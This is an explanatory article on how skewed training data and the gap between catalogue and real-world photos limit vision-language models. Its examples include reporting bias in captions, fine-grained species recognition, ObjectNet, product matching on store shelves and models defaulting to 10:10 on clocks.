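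The number of examples of a category in the paired data does not fully explain a model's accuracy on it. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about bird species. It scored nearly 90% on some species and about 30% on others, where guessing would give 50%. The team found almost no mention of any of these species in LLaVA's original training data, so the unevenness could hardly have come from there. They attribute much of it to what the underlying language model had already learned from text. After they trained LLaVA further with the same number of pictures for every species, it did well on all of them. But this training also gave the model more examples of every species, so it doesn't show that balance mattered more than quantity.

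Outsiders can't count the examples in a commercial model's private training data, so they have to use substitutes. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) used the frequency of eleven emotion words in Google's collection of digitised books. They compared these frequencies with how well models recognised the emotions in videos of faces, measured by F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL. With Chinese word frequencies, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.75 respectively.

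This evidence is suggestive but weak because there are only eleven data points, books differ from image captions, and contempt may be harder to read from a face than happiness. Two specialised video classifiers that Agarwal and colleagues trained on an unbalanced set of labelled clips also had trouble with contempt. One had an F1 score of 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt. The imbalance could explain the gap, but so could the difficulty of recognising contempt.

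### Things that captions leave out

A picture can contain a mug without teaching a model to link the mug's shape to the word "mug". If a photo of a mug beside a laptop is captioned "working from home today", the mug does little to help a contrastive model match the photo to its caption.

Reporting bias is the tendency of people to leave out what they consider obvious or unimportant. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to give as much information as the situation needs and no more. Someone posting a picture from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people. People also rarely mention what is absent from a picture, such as the lack of parrots in a photo of a cat and a dog.

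Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of information that people tend to omit from captions: position, number, what is absent, and what happens before or after. They searched LAION's two billion English captions for relevant words, then checked samples of 100 by hand to see whether the captions described that kind of information in the picture. Many did not, since a phrase such as "right of" also appears in "right of way". They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe position, 0.1% describe an absence, 0.2% describe what happens before or after, and 1.7% give a number. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

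CLIP models trained on LAION did badly at most of these. On a four-way test of whether one object was on, under, left or right of another, they scored between 26% and 31%, where guessing gives 25%. On captions with "not" they scored about 12%, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word and pick an attribute that the object did have. Across 32 versions of the model, more data and larger models did not improve answers about position or time, and barely improved those about absence. Scaling up improved counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding translated captions from other languages made the overall results worse, so the omissions do not seem peculiar to English speakers.

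The strongest evidence that people leave information out of captions by habit comes from a small experiment by Kamath and colleagues. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned images, 2 captions in 100 mentioned an absence and 2 mentioned a before or after. With instructions to include these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The photographs were the same, so the captions written under COCO's instructions had left out things that people could have described.

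They could not afford to collect a whole corpus this way. As a partial substitute, they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is modest and covers only one of the four skills.

Newer models can overcome these weaknesses. Qwen2-VL, an open model from 2024, scored 98.3% on the position test, and OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6%. Both did much worse on absence, at 56.1% and 64.7%. Their makers have not published the full training data, so it is unclear whether better captions or something else caused the improvement.

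Kamath and colleagues studied relations and numbers, not the names of objects, and they expect models to have less trouble with names and colours. People seldom write "yellow banana", but a model can learn "yellow" from other things and "banana" from other captions, then combine them. A model can't learn an object's name this way if captions hardly ever mention the object. Plugs, door hinges and the mug at the edge of a desk are plausible examples, although the study did not test them.

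*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* gives a rough estimate of how often captions don't match their pictures. It counts a pair as misaligned if none of the concepts found in the picture is also in the caption. Misaligned pairs made up 5.3% of LAION-400M, about 17% of each of two versions of Conceptual Captions, and 36.5% of a 15-million-image subset of Flickr's YFCC100M. Flickr users often write for friends who can already see the picture, which may explain the last figure.

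The true extent of omission is probably much greater, because one matching concept is enough for a picture to count as aligned. For example, a picture of a mug, a laptop and a lamp with the caption "my new laptop" counts, even though the caption doesn't mention the mug or the lamp. This particularly affects field photographs, which tend to show more objects. A corpus could include many pictures of mugs in use, but have captions that mention mugs only when they are for sale.

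### From broad groups to species

The general models of 2026 recognise common things very well, so researchers now test them on finer distinctions. Yu and colleagues assembled a benchmark of about a million questions on 280,000 images, from birds and dogs to wine bottles and skin conditions. On multiple-choice questions about birds, the open model InternVL3 scored 99.8% when the options were broad groups, such as bird and insect, 90.8% when they were different genera, such as albatross and gull, and 61.2% when they were species of the same genus, such as the black-footed and Laysan albatross.

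Yu and colleagues found the same decline in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two commercial models that were recent when the paper was published in June 2026. Accuracy in both also varied from one species or aircraft type to another. On questions about a bird's features, scores rose from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash for colour (47.2% to 61.2%) and bill length (71.8% to 86.0%), but fell slightly for shape (48.8% to 47.2%).

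*Bio-VQA* tests finer levels of biological classification. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), Rayeed, Ma and colleagues asked 18 open models to name the organism in each of 100,000 pictures at several of these levels. The pictures were spread equally over ten groups, such as birds, mosses and arachnids. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers, along with the scores for always giving the most common answer and for BioCLIP-2, a specialist model for identifying species.

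| Level | Average of 18 models | Most common answer | BioCLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Class | 54.5% | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| Order | 54.1% | 11.1% | 82.1% |
| Family | 38.2% | 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | 12.3% | 0.1% | 54.4% |

The best general model scored 26.9% on scientific names, about half of BioCLIP-2's score. The comparison favours BioCLIP-2, which had trained on the collection the pictures came from and chose from a fixed list of names, while the general models had to write the names themselves.

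Accuracy drops from phylum to species partly because species names are rarer in training data than "bird" or "insect", but also because there are thousands more species to choose from and the differences between them are smaller. A fairer test of frequency compares common and rare groups at the same level. Rayeed and colleagues ranked the groups at each level by their number of pictures in TreeOfLife-200M, the collection they had drawn on, and divided them into thirds. Average accuracy was 49.7% for the most common third, 34.2% for the middle third and 19.0% for the rarest. These averages include two versions of BioCLIP-2, but every model's accuracy fell in the same order.

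Rayeed and colleagues conclude that a species' prevalence in the training data controls how hard it is to classify. This goes further than their evidence, because they counted species in TreeOfLife-200M, a biologists' collection, and not in the general models' own training data. Species with few photographs may also be harder to classify because they are small, drab or hard to photograph. Still, the result fits what Zhang and colleagues found using actual training counts.

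Much of the models' difficulty seems to be in producing a name. When asked for an organism's common name, the 18 models gave the right one for 3.9% of pictures. When given four options, they chose correctly for 64.5% of the same pictures, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The wrong options came from the same class (other birds for a bird, for example) but were not necessarily close relatives, so a model could sometimes succeed by ruling out those that looked quite different. Someone who tested these models only with multiple-choice questions would greatly overestimate how often they could name the organism in a picture.

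Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in specialised fields. On images of aircraft seen from above, a simple classifier trained on Qwen3-VL's visual features was right 96.0% of the time, but the model itself answered only 71.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. On ordinary photographs of aircraft, the model did better, scoring 92.3% to the classifier's 55.7%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the classifier had labelled examples to learn from and the model did not. But the reversal would be expected if the web has plenty of captions naming airliners photographed from the ground and very few naming aircraft in satellite images.

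Larger models are more accurate, but whether they improve more on broad or narrow categories depends on how the improvement is measured. On Bio-VQA, the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 scored 18.7 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version for taxonomic class, but only 6.5 points higher for scientific name. Rayeed and colleagues take this to mean that scale mostly helps with broad categories. Proportionally, however, scientific names improved more, with correct answers rising by about half, compared with about a third for class. The larger version still gave the right scientific name for fewer than one picture in five.

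## Training on catalogue photographs and recognising objects in use

Sellers mostly photograph mugs for catalogues in the same way. The mug is new, clean and evenly lit, and it sits alone on a white background with its most recognisable side facing the camera. Mugs in use vary in all of these respects. Product pictures are common in web corpora, as the evidence from LAION-5B and DataComp showed, so a model can be trained on a great many pictures of mugs with hardly any variation in these conditions.

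### Why a model doesn't learn to ignore what never changes

Training adjusts a model according to its errors on the training pictures. If the background is white in every picture, none of them can expose a model that relies on the white. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a very simple model computes a score for "mug" like this, and answers "mug" if the score is above zero:

score = 3 × (how mug-like the shape is) + 4 × (how bright the background is) − 5

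Both quantities run from 0 to 1. On a white background, where brightness is 1, a mug scores 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and an object shaped nothing like a mug scores −1, so the model gets both right. In a dark sink with a brightness of 0.2, the same mug scores 3 + 0.8 − 5 = −1.2, and the model rejects it. A better formula would be 3 × shape − 1, which ignores the background. But the two formulas give identical scores on catalogue photographs, so no number of catalogue photographs can show which is better.

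Real networks combine millions of such terms. They also usually start from a model already trained on a broader collection, which has learned to ignore some changes in light and background. Training on a catalogue therefore rarely makes them fail completely in the field.

The mismatch also hurts performance in the other direction, as with the ImageNet classifier that did badly on shop pictures. Bai and colleagues also tested a more modern ImageNet classifier, and its average recall fell from 79% on ImageNet's pictures to 50% on the shops'. The shop pictures don't seem hard in themselves, because a classifier trained on them sorted 117 product types with 98% accuracy. The two tests used different categories, but the result suggests that unfamiliarity is the main problem.

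### Two early tests with product pictures

*Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (Saenko, Kulis and colleagues, 2010) introduced one of the first collections for measuring this problem, now called Office-31. It covers 31 kinds of object, including mugs, staplers and desk lamps, in pictures from Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. The Amazon pictures, about 90 per category, cover many designs of each object but few views, because they typically show it from one standard viewpoint under studio lighting.

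In one example of an extreme shift, two standard classifiers of the time were trained on one kind of picture and tested on another, as when a robot has learned from online images and must recognise objects in real surroundings. Accuracy fell from 54% to 20% for one classifier and from 61% to 19% for the other, while guessing would give about 3%. The proposed remedy was to learn a mathematical transformation that brings the two kinds of picture closer together, using objects with labelled pictures of both kinds. The transformation could then be applied to categories that had no labelled pictures from the new setting.

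A catalogue can also show a product from many angles without showing how it looks among other products. For *RPC*, Wei, Cui and colleagues (2019) photographed 200 supermarket products for a system that would read a whole shopping basket at the checkout. They put each product on a turntable and took a picture every 9 degrees with four cameras, which gave 160 views, or 320 for boxes and bags that they also turned over. They also took 30,000 pictures, each showing 3 to 20 items jumbled on a white board, and used 24,000 of these as the test set.

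A detector trained only on the 53,739 turntable pictures got the full list of products right in 0.01% of the test pictures. The turntable pictures showed each product from nearly every angle, but never two products together. Training on artificial checkout scenes, made by pasting in products cut out of those pictures, raised the score to 9.3%. Training on scenes that a second network had altered to imitate the light and shadows of real checkout pictures gave 45.6%, and training on the altered and unaltered scenes together gave 56.7%.

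The scoring is strict, because one mistake among a dozen items makes the whole list wrong. The best detector averaged only 0.89 counting errors per picture. The detector trained only on turntable photographs averaged 12.8, about as many as there were items, so it would have done badly under a more lenient measure too.

### ObjectNet, a test that varies the conditions on purpose

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* from photographs unlike those in a catalogue, paying nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph things in their own homes. For each picture, software randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations for the object. The worker's phone then displayed a box showing how to position the object. Workers rarely saw an example of the object, because an example might have led them to pick a typical one.

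The team kept 50,000 pictures of 313 household categories, including mugs, and discarded about as many. In 23% of cases, workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The team removed these photographs partly because models recognised the objects in them very easily.

ImageNet includes 113 of ObjectNet's categories. Six leading ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of these categories than on ImageNet's. One of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the plungers and drills but fewer than 5% of the plates and French presses. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects.

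Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the conditions they varied. For each category, they ranked the rooms, camera angles and rotations by accuracy, then averaged the rankings over all categories. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms and for camera angles, and about 20 for rotations. But ranking within each category exaggerates these differences. Each category has around 160 pictures, or 40 per room. At the model's overall accuracy of 29%, each room's score has a standard error of about 7 points, so one room would often come out well ahead by luck. The overall drop does not depend on this analysis.

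Training on some of ObjectNet's own pictures helped less than such training usually does. Accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per category and to 50% with 64. On other datasets, eight pictures typically added about 37 points. But the researchers retrained only the model's last layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much retraining the whole model would help.

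ObjectNet isolates pose, viewpoint and setting, which catalogues hold nearly constant. It tests the step from catalogue to field only indirectly, because the comparison is with ImageNet, which is not a catalogue. It is also easier than most real settings in some ways, because the objects are near the centre of the picture and rarely hidden.

Newer models have closed most of the gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of contrastive models from Meta called PE-core, gives zero-shot scores for these and for Google's SigLIP 2:

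| Model | Parameters in image network | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared categories | ObjectNet, all 313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, base | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| PE-core, base | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| PE-core, large | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
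| PE-core, giant | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

Accuracy on the shared categories rose by 16 points on ObjectNet and 7 points on ImageNet from the smallest PE-core model to the largest. Some of the improvement may come from image resolution, which doubled. Even the best models score about 10 points lower across all 313 ObjectNet categories than on the shared ones, so the 88% that papers usually quote overstates their accuracy on the full set.

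These models are from 2025 but have not fallen far behind. In the tests for *IronViT* (September 2026), PE-core and SigLIP 2 still had the best average zero-shot scores on ImageNet and four harder variants, which did not include ObjectNet. *TuringViT* (June 2026) reports ObjectNet scores between 75.3% and 84.4% for models of a more practical size. Its own model beat the large SigLIP 2 on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet.

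A model can improve on ImageNet while getting worse on ObjectNet. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), a small version of OpenAI's original CLIP scored 64.4% on ImageNet and 54.7% on ObjectNet. Further training on the 12-million-image version of Conceptual Captions raised its ImageNet score to 65.3–66.6%, depending on the training method, but lowered its ObjectNet score to 51.0–51.6%.

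A vision model can do well on ObjectNet without training on captions. Meta trained DINOv3 on images alone, and its largest version, with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet added on top, reached 79.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 66.4% for its predecessor, according to *DINOv3* (2025). Smaller versions of DINOv3 did much worse in two 2026 studies that used them as a starting point for narrower tasks.

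### Milling tools from a manufacturer's catalogue

Kettles and mugs are common on the web, so a large model has many chances to see them outside a catalogue. Many industrial parts have hardly been photographed outside catalogues. In *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start*, Madavath, Aubeeluck and colleagues (2026) studied one such part, the rotary milling tool, at the university TH Köln. These tools are small carbide heads with cutting teeth, and they come in several hundred variants. After production, a worker has to check that the tools on a pallet match the order sheet. Two tools can have the same outline and differ only in the spacing or direction of their teeth.

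The researchers wanted to automate this check, but there are no pictures from the packaging line until a system is installed, so they trained only on pictures from the manufacturer's catalogue. Of these, 770 were labelled with one of nine head shapes and 838 with one of 15 tooth profiles. Most of the pictures had both labels. The field test used 97 real photographs, 45 labelled by shape and 52 by profile, and the researchers used none of these for training or for choosing a model.

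The researchers first compared how well 41 ready-made networks separated the catalogue pictures without further training. DINOv3 was best for shape, and an older ImageNet classifier for tooth profile. They then trained networks to place pictures with the same label close together and those with different labels far apart. One version used a single network for combinations of shape and profile, and another used separate networks for shape and profile.

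| Model | Catalogue, overall | Field, shape | Field, tooth profile | Field, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.371 | 0.756 | 0.413 | 0.300 |
| One network | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.593 | 0.522 |
| Two networks | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.603 | 0.556 |

With two networks, training raised catalogue accuracy by 0.545 and field accuracy by 0.256, or 47% as much. The gap between the two accuracies grew from 0.071 to 0.360, so catalogue accuracy became a worse guide to field accuracy as the model improved.

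Madavath and colleagues define the overall field figures as the share of all 97 predictions that were right, but that share would have to lie between the scores for shape and profile, and 0.300 is lower than both. The figures are close to the products of the two scores (0.31, 0.51 and 0.54), so they look more like estimates of how often a model would get both right on the same tool. On that reading, the best model was good at recognising shape but mediocre at recognising teeth.

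The margins of error are also wide. With about 50 photographs, the 95% interval on a single score is roughly 0.10 to 0.15 either way, and the study can't distinguish the one-network version from the two-network version. If the field gain were 0.10 lower or higher, the surviving share would be 29% or 65% instead of 47%. The discussion of measurement below covers how many field photographs a test needs.

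An early mistake made the catalogue scores look even better. The catalogue lists the same tool with several surface treatments, such as coated and uncoated. When the team split the pictures at random, near-duplicates ended up in both the training and the test half, and catalogue accuracy was about 0.97, while field accuracy was near 0.51. The team then kept all pictures of a tool on the same side of the split, and the table shows the corrected figures. The correction removed only a small part of the gap, because the catalogue test half still contained only catalogue photographs.

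Of the eight changes the team tried outside the basic design, converting all pictures to greyscale helped most, adding 0.22 to field accuracy. The catalogue's pictures have colour grading that a factory camera will not reproduce, and the networks had apparently learned to use it. This is worse than a constant white background because, if the colour differs between product lines, it helps to predict the label in the catalogue, and training rewards the model for relying on it. The team found another sign of this when they tried to sort the catalogue by photographic style and got groups of tools with the same shape, because the manufacturer had photographed each product series in its own way.

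Greyscale works here because shape and teeth, not colour, define these tools. It would be a poor choice for telling lemons from limes. Removing colour also does not guarantee that a model will transfer. One network received only the edges in each picture, which contain no colour. It was second best at grouping the catalogue pictures by tooth profile, but did worse in the field than networks with no further training.

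The only other change that helped was comparing each tool with the articles on the order sheet instead of the whole catalogue, which added 0.11. The team measured this gain on networks without further training, using order sheets to which it had added invented alternatives. A real sheet names a single tool, so the benefit in the factory is unknown. Higher resolution made no measurable difference, and none of seven other networks did better than the one already in use.

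Madavath and colleagues consider the gap a lower bound, because their field photographs did not come from a packaging line, where glare on the metal would make recognition harder. The photographs also covered only seven of the 15 tooth profiles. Manual inspection requires more than 99% reliability, so none of these models could replace the worker.

### Matching products on Walmart's shelves

Walmart has a similar problem on a much larger scale, but it also has photographs from its stores. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin, 2026) describes a system that identifies the products in a photograph of a whole section of shelving. A detector first cuts out each product, often leaving a crop that is blurred, rotated or partly hidden. An image network then turns the crop into an embedding, and the system picks the product whose catalogue picture has the closest embedding.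 Adding a new product only requires adding its catalogue pictures to the database.

The test had 5,043 crops and 2,155 candidate products. DINOv3 ranked the right product first for 53.83% of the crops, and Google's commercial model Gemini-Embedding-2 did so for 68.71%. After the Walmart team trained DINOv3 further, it ranked the right product first for 80.73% of the crops and in the top five for 94.70%.

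For this training they used 196,531 labelled store photographs of 26,910 products, along with catalogue pictures. Each training example has a store photograph q, a catalogue picture p of the same product and a catalogue picture n of a different one. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

loss = max(0, distance²(q, p) − distance²(q, n) + α)

The distances are between embeddings, and α is a fixed margin. The loss is zero only when the store photograph is closer to its own catalogue picture than to the other product's by at least that margin. If the network responds to shelf lighting or blur, q moves away from p and the loss rises. The network therefore has to learn to ignore them, which it could never learn from catalogue photographs alone.

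The team refined the choice of pictures in three stages. The first stage used each product's main picture as p and a random product from the same category as n, and reached 73.77%. Later stages used more similar products as n and the catalogue picture whose view best matched the store photograph as p. The first stage produced about three-quarters of the total improvement over DINOv3, so most of the benefit came from basic training on matched pairs.

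DINOv3, a strong general model, was wrong on almost half of the crops, which is evidence of a gap. It is unclear how much of this comes from the change of setting. Many packages differ only in size or flavour, and a model could confuse them even in perfect pictures. Matching one catalogue picture to another would have separated the two problems, but the study reports no such test. Difficulty also varied by category. Gemini-Embedding-2 got 15% of painkillers and 95% of frozen pizzas right. The fine-tuned model did better on painkillers (61%) but worse on pizzas (79%).

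In the same study, when the team removed every test product from the training data, accuracy was 80.23%, only half a percentage point lower. This counts against the worry about catalogues, because the model had only catalogue pictures of those products and still recognised them on the shelf about as well as products it had trained on. What it had learned about the difference between catalogue and shelf pictures carried over to new products, much as Saenko and colleagues had hoped in 2010. Training on only six product categories gave 75.77%, and accuracy rose steadily as the team added more.

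A recogniser doesn't need field photographs of every product, as long as it has trained on field photographs of many others. Zhang and colleagues at Walmart correctly describe their system as needing no store photographs of new stock, but it depended on nearly 200,000 labelled photographs of existing stock.

Packaged goods are also a favourable case, because the box on the shelf carries the same printed design as the box in the catalogue. The model has to find the same object under worse conditions. To recognise mugs in general, it would also have to handle designs that no catalogue picture showed. The new products were in the same kind of store as the old ones, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do in a customer's kitchen.

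The milling-tool team had no matched pairs. They plan to install the catalogue-trained system anyway and have it pass uncertain cases to human inspectors, whose decisions would provide the first labelled photographs from the packaging line.

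## Clocks that always show 10:10 and other default answers

Sellers who photograph watches keep the background and lighting the same, and they also set the hands to about ten past ten. In an image search for "watch", most of the analogue watches show that time, according to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* (January 2026). Sellers have long believed that the pose attracts buyers, and *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which people responded more positively to products shown that way.

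An hour hand and a minute hand can show 720 different times. A corpus could therefore hold millions of clock faces, with a huge share at 10:10 and only a handful at 4:37, and counting the clocks would not reveal the imbalance.

*It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces TickTockVQA, a collection of 12,483 real-world pictures of analogue clocks from seven sources, including COCO, ImageNet and the 12-million-image version of Conceptual Captions. Times such as 10:10 were so common that the team kept only some of the pictures showing them. Even after this, 1,759 of the clocks showed an hour of 10 and only 754 showed an hour of 6. The team did not publish the proportions before trimming, so the size of the skew in a raw web corpus is still unknown.

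### Models that answer "10:10"

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, found a matching habit in multimodal language models. Their test, MeasureBench, has 2,442 questions about clocks, gauges, rulers and other instruments, about half with photographs and the rest with computer-generated images. The team deliberately left out photographs of clocks at 10:10, and their software spread the times on the generated clocks evenly, so "10:10" was wrong for every clock photograph and nearly every generated clock. The table shows how often some of the models answered "10:10" when shown a clock.

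| Model | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.88% | 50.74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.73% | 15.56% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.66% | 7.78% |
| GPT-5 | 20.34% | 6.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.27% | 16.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86% | 3.33% |
| Grok 4 | 3.39% | 4.81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00% | 1.85% |

Random guessing among the 720 possible times would produce "10:10" about 0.14% of the time. GPT-5's rate was far higher, at 20.34%, though the percentages fit a set of only 118 clock photographs, which would make that 24 answers.

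A model can avoid the 10:10 default and still read instruments poorly. Grok 4 rarely answered 10:10, but it had the lowest score of all 18 models on MeasureBench's photographs, with 7.5% of its answers correct across all instruments.

The tendency to answer "10:10" may come partly from the language model. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters have visual encoders of the same size and differ mainly in their language models. The two smaller versions answered "10:10" for 21% to 24% of the photographs, and the largest for 73%. Lin and colleagues suggest that patterns learned by a language model can sometimes override what the picture shows.

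The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,900 generated images, 100 for each of 39 instrument designs, with clock times spread evenly. Training rewarded readings that fell within the accepted range and had the right unit. On the photographs, the model's "10:10" answers fell from 28 (23.73%) to 4 (3.39%).

Lin and colleagues infer from the pattern of answers that the default probably comes from advertisements and product listings, but they did not count the clock times in any model's training corpus. The training result shows that the habit can be removed, but it is weaker evidence of where the habit came from, because a model that earns no reward for a wrong "10:10" would learn to stop giving that answer wherever it had picked it up. The model still read instruments poorly after training. Its accuracy on all the photographs rose from 14.6% to 19.7%, and the largest gains were mainly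 on simple instruments, such as dials with one needle.

### How a common answer can outweigh the picture

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how a skewed corpus could produce these errors. For a clock that really shows 4:37, it gives:

odds of 10:10 over 4:37 after looking = (odds before looking) ÷ (how strongly the picture favours 4:37 over 10:10)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the clocks in a corpus show 10:10 and the other 719 times share the remaining 70% equally, at about 0.097% each. Then 10:10 is about 308 times as likely as 4:37 before the model sees the picture. If the picture is slightly blurred and favours 4:37, the correct time, by 20 to 1, dividing 308 by 20 leaves 10:10 about 15 times as likely. The picture would have to favour 4:37 by more than 308 to 1 to make it the likelier of the two. If all times were equally common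 in the corpus, the same blurred picture would make 4:37 the likelier answer by 20 to 1.

Guessing 10:10 would be sensible for a catalogue where 30% of watches show that time, but a working clock on a kitchen wall shows it for only two minutes a day.

Neural networks don't carry out this calculation explicitly. But training rewards answers that were often right in the corpus, and these are the safest answers when a model can't make out the hands. The formula also implies that a skewed corpus does little harm to a model that reads the hands accurately enough. If a model can tell from the hands that 4:37 is 10,000 times as likely as 10:10, it will answer correctly despite the skew.

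### Image generators draw the same time

Two papers from late 2026 report the same default in image generators. In October, Cazzaniga had 52 of them draw three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks side by side. When the request didn't specify a time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga also asked the 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in three different ways.

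| What the request included | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Two of the 20 models could not accept a drawing, so the last row covers 18. When Cazzaniga repeated the test on another platform with 12 of the models, the drawing again helped most and the description in words did no better than digits.

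GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 for all three text-only requests. With the drawing attached, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine pictures right, so it could draw hands in other positions. In a pilot study, six pictures had the requested time written on the dial, such as in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10.

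AI models read the clocks in these pictures without being given the generator's name or the requested time. The two main models agreed on 96% of the dials, but no person has checked a sample of those readings. The drawing also led some generators to make plainer dials, which may be easier to draw and to read. Cazzaniga considers training data a plausible source of the default but did not test this.

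*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) reports on four older generators that were asked to draw 48 different clock times, all on the quarter-hour, in 20 styles. Fewer than 1% of the pictures had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position, which is one minute for the minute hand. When requests varied, the time drawn most often was 10:10 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (33.7% of readable clocks), Flux.1 (26.2%), Flux.2 (48.0%) and Google's Nano Banana (47.0%).

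They then trained one of the four, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 10,406 generated clock pictures in which 10:10 was rarer than the average time. When the training captions gave the time as text, accuracy stayed below 1%. When the model received each hand's angle as its sine and cosine, accuracy rose to 63–78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. Sine and cosine work well for this because they change smoothly around the dial, so 11:59 and 12:00 have nearly the same values.

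This result limits how much of the failure skewed training data can explain. The text-only version was trained on a wide range of times but still could not draw the requested one, apparently because it never learned to connect a written time with the angles of the hands. However, Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an old model, and the team adjusted only a small part of it. Judging by the two GPT models, current generators can learn the connection.

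### How well models read clocks now

The best models have improved quickly. ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025, has 180 clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored dials or only an hour hand, and 37 of the clocks show impossible times. At launch, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The median error was three minutes for the people and an hour for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models read a clock correctly, they could almost always add hours or convert the time to another time zone, so the difficulty was in reading the clock.

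By January 2026 the top score had reached 39.4%, which an undated ClockBench leaderboard credits to Qwen3-VL-235B. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April, gives a top score of 50.1%. In September 2026, Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* reported 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol Max, compared with 90.7% for people. Illingworth says scores rose because anyone can generate as many labelled clocks as they like. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see whether the developers did so.

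Results from Güzelant and colleagues also suggest that GPT-5.6 may still struggle with times that fall between the five-minute marks. They used GPT-5.6 and a specialised clock-reading network to check how often their generator had drawn the right time. When the specialised network read the clocks, the generator's measured accuracy was almost the same for quarter-hours (77.7%) as for times whose minutes were not a multiple of five (77.6%). When GPT-5.6 read them, the figures were 71.8% and 50.7%. If the generator drew both kinds equally well, GPT-5.6 misread many more of the in-between times. Rounding to the nearest five minutes could cause a drop like this, because the scoring allowed an error of only about one minute. The team did not investigate the difference, and the specialised network's readings could have been the wrong ones.

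Small open models are much weaker. In results from March 2026, Llama-3.2-11B correctly read 1.4% of the clocks in TickTockVQA's 5,247 test pictures, InternVL3-8B 2.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 6.0%. A reading counted as correct if it was within two minutes of the true time. Choi and colleagues then trained some of these models on 7,236 other pictures from their collection, which raised Llama's score to 45.8% and Qwen's to 20.3%. Extra training in telling the hour hand from the minute hand raised them to 46.2% and 23.1%.

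The kind of picture mattered more than the number. When the team trained Qwen on simple computer-drawn clocks instead, it scored no higher than 18.3%, even with a million of them. It learned more from 7,236 pictures of real scenes, which have odd viewing angles, shadows, reflections and unusual dials. These pictures resemble field photographs much more than catalogue photographs, although some came from web collections that contain both.

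The trained Llama model did worst on wristwatches, reading 28.0% correctly, compared with 62.7% for illustrated clocks. Choi and colleagues attributed this to small dials, reflections in the glass and blur. Wristwatches are also the timepieces that sellers most often photograph at 10:10, but the team did not test whether this contributed to the errors.

### Are models simply bad at judging angles?

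Another explanation for all these errors is that models are bad at working out where a hand points. IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, summarises a study in which its researchers found that models struggle to find the hands, judge their directions and convert these into a time, even on simple clocks. If this explanation is right, models fall back on "10:10" because they can't read the dial.

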